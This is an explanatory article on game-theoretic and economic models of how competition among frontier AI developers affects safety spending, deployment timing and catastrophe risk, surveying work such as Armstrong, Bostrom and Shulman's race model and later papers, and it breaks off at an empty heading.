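# Coordinating risk-taking among competing frontier AI developers

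## Why each developer's choice differs from the jointly best one

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company decides for itself when to deploy a new model and how to divide its spending between capability and safety. If a model causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, including the company's rivals and people who have never used AI. Economists and AI governance researchers therefore ask how far these separate decisions depart from the ones the companies would make together, and what could narrow the gap.

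In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow down together, which he argued would let them do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

### Deployment and investment

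A company that delays release can test its model for longer, but it may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies choosing when to release. It assumes that a company that releases first with a safe model keeps more than half of the later market, because user data improve the model and customers find it hard to switch. Much of the worry about racing rests on a similar assumption, which may not hold for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that latecomers can free-ride on the pioneer's research and enter with better information about the market. If releasing first brings little advantage, companies have little reason to neglect safety to release sooner.

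The investment decision concerns money, staff and above all compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a company uses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a company's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In his illustrative scenario, a company at full speed puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. He assumes these shares rather than estimating them from any company's accounts. Whatever the true shares, a chip running safety experiments cannot be used at the same time to train a stronger model. A developer's safety-performance tradeoff is the speed or capability it gives up for more safety.

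A developer's decisions about whether to delay and how much to spend on safety also affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its most capable system stays within a "safety range", the levels of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research widens the range, and risk evaluation tracks how close the system is to the edge. If competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop at the edge, the developer gets much less benefit from the money it spends on evaluation.

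### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. It can distort a release decision even when a company has no rivals, which is the case Choi and colleagues consider first. They assume that the company earns a profit of 1 if its model is safe and itself loses L through liability if the model is unsafe, which has probability λ. With a single period and no chance to test first, the company gains from deploying when (1 − λ) − λL is positive, that is, when λ is below 1/(1 + L).

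Consumers gain C from a safe model, and an unsafe one does harm D, of which the company pays only L. The cutoff for society is therefore (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). Suppose, for illustration, that consumers gain as much as the company earns, the harm is 38 times the profit, and the company would have to pay 4 times its profit. It would deploy at any risk below 20%, although the cutoff for society is 5%. Raising its liability to 19 times its profit would lower its cutoff to 5%. But Askell and colleagues note that a sufficiently large harm may exceed what any company or insurer can cover, so a court might not be able to collect that much.

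Competition adds another externality, because a company that releases early takes business from its rivals and ignores their loss just as it ignores the public's. This is why Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead companies to deploy too early even after liability has aligned their joint interests with society's. In their model and in Gan's, the "jointly best" choice maximises the companies' combined payoff. That payoff includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the companies have to pay for it, so the jointly best choice can still be too dangerous for everyone else.

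### How small risks add up

Aggregate risk is the probability of catastrophe from all developers' actions combined. Marginal risk is how much one developer's action adds to that probability, given what the others are already doing.

If five developers each have a model with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the probability that all five models are safe is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the aggregate risk is 9.6%. If one developer withdraws, the aggregate risk falls only to 7.8%, so each can truthfully report that it adds less than two percentage points. With ten developers, the aggregate risk is 18.3%, but the tenth adds only about 1.7 points. Each additional developer therefore raises the total risk while making every developer's own contribution smaller. A rule that lets any developer proceed if it adds no more than 2 percentage points would allow all ten to proceed.

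Aggregate risk is lower when the models share the same danger. If all five depend on the same training method, and the 2% is the chance that this method is unsafe, then the first release brings the aggregate risk to 2% and the other four add nothing. Choi and colleagues represent the degree of sharing by a correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent risks to 1 for a fully shared risk. If each of two models has probability λ of being unsafe, the probability that both are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). When λ is 2%, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 3.96% when ρ is 0, about 3% when ρ is 0.5, and 2% when ρ is 1.

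Another reason the first developer can bring most of the danger is that humanity can be destroyed only once. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone and, having built it, a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to build one determines the outcome. The chance of extinction is 72% with one such developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, but that is not much of a reason to approve of what it is doing.

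How much a second risky model adds to the total danger depends on the kind of harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. Once one sufficiently capable and poorly guarded model is available, a second may add little danger, provided that the terrorist knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. They doubt that all three conditions hold. With loss of control over an AI system, the risks look closer to independent. Two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control could pose roughly twice the danger of one, and the total would be higher still if several escaped systems made one another more dangerous, as they might.

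Marginal risk also depends on the baseline it is measured against, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different ones, including human performance, an earlier state of the world and competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. This reasoning is especially tempting in the shared-danger case, because every developer can say that somebody else was going to be first anyway.

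### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how these incentives interact, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates. Two developers each choose to rush or to wait. If only one rushes, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If both rush or both wait, each earns 5. Every early release carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and every delayed release a 1% risk, and these risks are independent. A developer left behind still releases later, which adds its own 1% risk. A catastrophe subtracts 40 from each developer's earnings.

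If both wait, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, and each developer expects 5 − 0.0199 × 40 = 4.20. The other entries use the same calculation, except that the last column uses a loss of 60 instead of 40.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of catastrophe | Own payoff, loss of 40 | Own payoff, loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 1.99% | 4.20 | 3.81 |
| Rush | Wait | 10.9% | 5.64 | 3.46 |
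| Wait | Rush | 10.9% | −4.36 | −6.54 |
| Rush | Rush | 19% | −2.60 | −6.40 |

With a loss of 40, rushing yields 5.64 and waiting 4.20 against a rival that waits. Against a rival that rushes, rushing yields −2.60 and waiting −4.36. Rushing is better either way, so both rush, and each ends up 6.80 worse off than if both had waited. They would have done better even to release nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where firms divide resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

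Both developers rushing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its own choice alone. With a loss of 40, it is the only equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer rushes because it ignores the harm to its rival. By moving early against a waiting rival, a developer gains 5 in earnings and adds 8.9 percentage points of risk, which gives it an expected loss of 3.56. The rival bears the same expected loss and also loses 5 in earnings, so the two developers together earn no more and face greater risk.

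With a loss of 60, the extra danger lowers the rusher's payoff by 5.35, more than the 5 it gains. Waiting is now the best reply to waiting (3.81, against 3.46 for rushing), but rushing is still the best reply to rushing (−6.40, against −6.54 for waiting). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice: both wait, or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a "trust dilemma" and argues that it describes a race between states to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because such a race would be so dangerous.

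The two games need different remedies. With a loss of 40, each developer would break a promise to wait even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so the promise needs enforcement that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for early release. With a loss of 60, a developer that is confident its rival will wait has no reason to rush, so the remedy is credible evidence of what the rival is doing. A developer will wait if it puts the chance that its rival waits above about 29%. If the loss were 57, that threshold would be about 83%, so getting both developers to wait can still be hard in an assurance game.

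The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a loss of about 56. Above about 62, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does, so each developer's best choice is also the jointly best one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same sequence in a much richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is.

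The conclusion that a large enough catastrophe deters everyone depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the danger is wholly shared, so that one early release brings the full 10% and a second adds nothing. Once a rival has rushed, a developer faces the same 10% whether it follows or waits. Following earns it 5 and waiting earns it 0, so following is better however large the loss. Two developers that trust each other can still both wait if the loss is above about 56. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further. In its model, the catastrophe term is identical in every player's payoff and cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying, so players race as if there were no danger. Its disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is over whether a developer's own restraint lowers the danger it faces.

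### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues treat responsible AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else.

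A developer's payoff is a if both developers cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. If it believes the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when p × a + (1 − p) × b exceeds p × c + (1 − p) × d. Five factors make this condition easier to meet, and each has a counterpart in the two-developer game.

| Factor | What it means | Loss of 40 | Loss of 60 |
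|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A high p | No p is enough | p above 29% is enough |
| Shared upside | A high a: both gain from waiting | 4.20 | 3.81 |
| Low exposure | A high b: waiting alone costs little | −4.36 | −6.54 |
| Low advantage | A low c: rushing alone earns little | 5.64 | 3.46 |
| Shared downside | A low d: both suffer from rushing | −2.60 | −6.40 |

Raising the loss helped through low advantage and shared downside, but it made exposure worse, because a developer that waits alone has more to lose if its rival rushes ahead. A forecast of greater loss can therefore make a company less willing to hold back if it doubts that others will.

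In other industries, market pressure, liability and regulation already make defecting less attractive. Customers who avoid unsafe products and the prospect of lawsuits both reduce what a company gains by defecting, and regulators can fine the company or prevent it from defecting. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and regulators may struggle to as well. Close competition also makes defecting more attractive by raising the reward for a small gain in speed.

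Trust, unlike the other four, reinforces itself. A company that shows it is holding back gives its rivals reason to do the same, and one caught cheating gives them reason to stop holding back. Repeated dealings help because a developer that defects today can expect retaliation tomorrow. A one-shot game omits this, which makes it too pessimistic. It also leaves out that companies can invest in safety to any degree, that they may underinvest without realising it, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. If an agreement is unclear about what counts as a breach, rivals have no definite act to retaliate against.

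## Mathematical models of competition and safety

In the two-developer game, each side could only rush or wait. Race models let a developer choose any level of safety, so researchers can use them to calculate how much competition reduces safety and which conditions make the reduction larger. Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

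### A race to finish first

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect this probability, because their systems are never used.

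A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of itself. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams usually differ in skill by more than 1, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on how much each team cuts corners.

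Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (A company may know what staff and chips it has but not how hard the problem is.) Every team then faces the same decision, so in the symmetric equilibrium all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the difference between 1 and 1 − e matters only if the winning AI is safe. The expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
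- With probability 1/n it was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). If this formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

| Number of teams | Risk with μ = 1 and e = 1 | Risk with enmity halved, or μ doubled |
|---|---|---|
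| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

An extra team raises the risk because it makes each team less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster. With five teams, a team expects to lose four times out of five, and in those cases its own precautions would have protected nobody. The extra team does not make cutting corners more effective, since a cut of ε adds ε/μ to the chance of winning however many rivals there are.

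Cutting safety gives no team an advantage, because all of them cut it equally. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If they had agreed on complete safety, each would have had the same even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. With five teams, the expected payoff is 0.04 without the agreement and 0.2 with it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce n, and sharing discoveries or forming joint projects to reduce e. They see less scope for changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour lines of research where taking risks brings little advantage. These proposals assume that teams do not know capabilities. In the model, knowing them never makes the race safer.

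### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A developer may race because it wants to take the prize from its rivals, or because much of the harm from its speed falls on those rivals. Gan tries to separate these two incentives. In his illustrative scenario, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe can start at any lab and destroys what all three stand to gain.

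Arriving first helps a lab win a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. The decisiveness of the contest is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
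|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk, and ending the contest alone removes 63 of them. The contest's share of the reduction depends on whether Gan removes the contest first or the labs' undercounting of danger. If each lab counts the full danger that its own research creates but still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the 69-point reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight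 to every reason for speed, including the prize.

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from a published scenario and set the decisiveness of the contest at whatever value would make three labs use 50% of their compute for capability research. He therefore partly assumed the contest's importance. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of decisiveness produces that 50%. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, and it ends in under six years only because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do.

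The finding that risk rises with the number of competitors is better supported, because models with quite different assumptions agree on it. Gan gives each new lab its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. When Gan lets each additional lab add its own danger, labs may respond by slowing down, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

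### Leaders and laggards

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rivals that learn during the race. The rivals are states seeking military or political advantage, so the model applies to companies only to the extent that a market offers a comparably decisive prize.

Each rival has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may advance by one level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. A more capable version is more likely to win. The risk of disaster is high if a rival deploys at the limit of its knowledge and lower if it deploys one level below. A rival that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for both sides if there is a disaster.

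When two rivals are tied at level 2 and both are waiting for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, and so an expected loss of e/2, where e is enmity. If one of them deploys the weaker version now, the attempt has a chance w of ending the race, by victory or disaster, and a chance d of causing a disaster. Deploying removes w × e/2 of that rival's expected loss but adds d, so it is better than waiting when w × e is greater than 2d. If w is 20% and d is 1%, deploying is better at any enmity above 0.1.

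A laggard at level 1 makes a similar calculation with both sides of it enlarged. It is more likely to lose by waiting, which makes gambling more attractive. But the weak version is the most it understands, so deploying it carries the high risk instead of the low one. Stafford and colleagues find that its choice depends on enmity and on how well the weak version works:

- If either is low enough, nobody deploys until the technology is safe.
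- At middling values the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one.
- If both are high, the laggard gambles at once. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better.

They prove this for a limited range of risks and rates of learning, and their numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely. A leader therefore does not reliably make the race safer by pulling slightly further ahead. The most dangerous rival is far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for this, although its finding about race position came from exploratory analysis and its participants put only themselves at risk.

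The laggard is much more benign in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When joint restraint works in their model, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may pause to let it do so. This is safe because they assume that only the most advanced technology creates danger, so a laggard adds no risk by copying what the leader has already done, however careless it is. That assumption may be reasonable for risks that come from capability itself, but it leaves out a laggard that reaches the same capability with worse safeguards.

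### Whether safer technology lowers the risk

Stafford and colleagues find that progress in safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both rivals avoid the most powerful versions of their technology as long as deploying these carries a risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, they deploy them at every stage of the race. If researchers reduce the risk from 21% to 16% and the other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the rivals now deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided.

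Safer technology can lead rivals to take more risk, an effect called risk compensation, but only if they were holding back. If they are already deploying their most powerful versions, any safety improvement reduces the total risk. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful when enmity is high, because rivals are then less likely to hold back.

Gan finds a weaker version of the same effect. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the labs put all the rest into capability research, raising that share from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%. If safety research instead became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

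In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. The technology is harmless below a threshold of capability, which safety research raises at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Two firms that keep exactly to the threshold run no risk and give up only 1 − g in speed. The hazard needed to make this restraint worthwhile is proportional to 1 − g, so raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the required hazard by four fifths. But if the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

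Stafford and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about what safety research achieves. The first model covers research that makes a dangerous system somewhat less dangerous, and the second covers research that makes a given level of capability entirely safe. Partial improvements are probably more common, which is a reason to take risk compensation seriously. In both models, competitors cannot choose how much safety research to do, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also treats the rate of safety learning as given.

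### When unsafe strategies spread by imitation

The models described so far assume that developers calculate their best response. Evolutionary game theory instead studies which strategies become common, assuming only that players tend to copy whoever is doing better, with occasional mistakes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a race with many development steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first player to complete them all wins a large prize. Players who finish at the same time share the prize.

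Safe players give up some payoff at every step and move at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid that loss and move faster, at speed v, but with probability p a setback wipes out all their gains. A third type plays safe at first and then copies its rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe players share the prize v times sooner than two safe players would, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, universal safety is therefore better for the players when v × (1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v.

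In a population divided evenly between the two strategies, a safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. Unsafe players therefore win three times as much on average, and v times sooner, so safety spreads only when 3v × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The copying strategy changes neither this threshold nor the earlier one. If unsafe players are 50% faster, the earlier threshold is 33% and this one is 78%.

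| Chance of a setback | Better for the players as a group | What spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful: delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

In a long race, the benefits at each step matter more than the distant prize, so safe players and copying players do well even at moderate risk. Under some conditions, players are more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues recommend policies that encourage risk-taking in those cases.

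The same four researchers then studied rewards and punishments in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). Punishing all unsafe behaviour helps in the middle zone but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. According to a later overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing only those who break a voluntary commitment to safety avoids most of this harm to innovation.

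The advice against regulating low-risk races does not carry over to catastrophes, because the model counts only the players' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when a setback also hits the other racers, but the model still omits harm to people outside the race. At a 10% risk and a speed advantage of 50%, ignoring safety leaves the players 35% better off. If each setback also did outsiders harm equal to three times the prize, that harm would be much larger than the players' gain. For a catastrophe that kills large numbers of people, the range of conditions in which regulation does damage would shrink to almost nothing. The more durable lesson is that the behavior that spreads among racers can differ from the behavior that is best even for them. In this example, the two differ over a range of risks 44 percentage points wide.

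### Computing power and the safety tax

Safety researchers use "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying an AI system that acts as intended rather than an equally capable one that does not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how this cost interacts with the price of compute. In the model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

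In the model, performance grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding disaster grow with the compute used for safety, raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. So θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, doubling both lowers that chance to about 86% when θ is 2 and raises it to about 91% when θ is 0.5. When identical developers compete, more expensive compute therefore makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues could not prove this or their other results in general, so they checked them by computing equilibria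 for many combinations of settings.

This matters for proposals to restrict or tax compute, because nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, but this is weak evidence about systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

Subsidizing compute for a single developer has a less predictable effect. A small subsidy can intensify the race and reduce safety. A very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can take the time to be almost completely safe, but only if developers value beating their rivals and do not also want powerful AI sooner for its own sake. When the safety tax is fairly heavy, a subsidy of ordinary size is better given to the more productive developer, because helping the weaker one closes the gap and leads both to neglect safety. When the tax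 is very heavy, giving no subsidy can be best.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that more resources can help or harm, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence. When there are few firms, they also let each firm devote more to safety. Above the critical number, where firms race for something with negative expected value, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explained that a firm would stay in such a race because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

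### One winner, one disaster and costly safety

Most of these results depend on losing being much worse than winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this gap an explicit variable, W, in a game between two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W has the same role as enmity. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. Suppose the two are evenly matched and each gets 0 in a disaster. If both hold back, each expects 1 − W/2. Racing alone would be worth 0.85 even if it made victory certain, so it is the better choice only when W is above 0.3. W may well be lower than that for companies that can share a market or catch up with the next model.

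*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits that rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, and either can permanently stop development and keep earning. Advancing the frontier creates a risk of catastrophe. A firm prefers to continue, even if its rival has stopped, as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. For example, it continues if another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. Once the added risk exceeds the percentage gain in profits, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither develops past that point. Competition still leads them to develop at least as far as a monopolist would.

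When firms share a market, competition can even make them release too slowly. In a theoretical model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can release its AI model now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, so a firm may wait for its rival to release first. When private testing is poor and the two firms' AI models are similar, this can lead to fewer early releases than would be best for the two firms together. As the chance that an AI model is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, until the risk is so high that no firm would release early anyway.

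That result depends on disasters being recoverable. In the model, a firm withdraws an unsafe product, the harm stops and the market carries on. Nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if it kills them, so waiting for others to experiment makes sense when the risk is fraud or faulty medical advice, but not when it is an irreversible loss of control.

Armstrong and colleagues make the opposite simplification, assuming that there is at most one disaster and only the winner can cause it. Suppose instead that every team eventually uses its system and each system can independently cause a disaster that ruins everyone. With μ and e both at 1, the teams would choose the same level of safety as before, but the risk would rise from 50% to 75% with two teams and from 80% to more than 99.9% with five. Jensen and colleagues ran their model under both assumptions. Their results about the general price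 of compute and about very large subsidies held under both, but the best developer to give a smaller subsidy to sometimes changed.

The most debatable assumption is that safety always slows a developer down. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, citing self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe. Gan's model cannot represent this case because customer revenue does not affect what a lab wants.

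Suppose the Armstrong model also included customers who reward safety enough to restore half of the score that a team loses by being careful. The equilibrium level of safety would double, up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both set to 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. If customers restored the whole loss, no team would have a reason to reduce safety.

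How far this applies to frontier AI depends on the kind of safety. Businesses want models that follow instructions, keep data private and avoid embarrassing mistakes, so a developer can win customers by providing these qualities. But a customer has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, even if it can judge that risk perfectly. A catastrophe would harm the customer whichever developer caused it, and the customer's own purchase hardly changes the odds. Developers likewise have too little reason to build the safer model.

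## Mathematical models of what rivals know about each other

A frontier developer knows much more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals'. The risks given so far for the Armstrong model are for the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when each team knows only its own capability (private information) and when every team knows everyone's (public information). Either kind of knowledge can make the race much more dangerous. Which is worse depends on enmity (e) and on μ, the importance of skill compared with risk-taking.

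### When a team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can base its safety level on x. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In this equilibrium, each team plans a safety level for every capability it might have, and no team expects to gain by changing its plan, given what it believes about the others.

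If every team sets its safety at a fixed fraction k of its capability x, each team's score is x − kx, or (1 − k)x. Let P be a team's chance of winning, and suppose that team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- The cut raises its score by ε. A rival's score rises by only 1 − k for each extra unit of capability, so the team can now beat rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. It has to beat all n − 1 of them, so its chance of winning rises by P × (n − 1) × ε/((1 − k) × x). Winning instead of losing is worth e × kx, which makes the expected gain P × ε × (n − 1) × e × k/(1 − k).
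- With probability P it was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is P × ε.

The two are equal when (n − 1) × e × k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1). The rule is therefore s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If two teams compete with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each knows its own capability, it sets its safety at two thirds of that capability, so even the strongest possible team accepts a 33% risk. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 4/9 and the overall risk of disaster is 56%.

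Weak teams cut safety most, because they seldom win and so seldom bear the consequences. Their cuts bring their scores closer to those of the strong teams. In this example, the gaps between scores are a third the size of the gaps between capabilities, so a safety cut of 0.01 is enough to overtake a rival whose capability is 0.03 higher. This makes cutting safety three times as effective, so the strong teams do it too.

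### When everyone's capability is public

Only the top two teams matter when information is public. Let Δ be the leader's gap over the second team, and s the leader's safety level. The second team can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ below s. By doing so, it gives up Δ in safety and gains e × s from not losing to a rival, so it has no reason to try unless e × s exceeds Δ. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken, again up to a maximum of 1.

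For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of slightly less than 0.2. Accepting defeat gives it 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe. When μ is 1, the lead is that large in a quarter of races between two teams, and the average risk over all races is 42%.

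### Why the more dangerous case changes

| Two teams | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but private and public information swap second and third place. Part of the reason is that lowering enmity (e) increases safety more under public information than under private information. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader can maintain under public information, from Δ to 2Δ, but raises safety under private information only from half of capability to two thirds.

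The result also depends on μ. Under private information, a winner takes risks only if its capability is low, and a team with low capability wins only if its rivals are weak too. Under public information, a winner takes risks if its nearest rival is close behind. Both situations become rarer as μ grows, but two weak teams become rare much faster than two closely matched ones. With e at 0.5, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 19% to 5% under private information, but only from 23% to 12% under public information.

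Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer with public information than with private information until μ reaches 1.67. With an enmity of 1, public and private information are equally dangerous up to a μ of 1, and public information is more dangerous above that.

Private information also produces an exception to the rule that more competitors mean more danger. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. This is a weak argument for breaking up AI companies because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, the separated teams would have to forget what they knew about one another.

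They suggest encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. But they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### Adding luck

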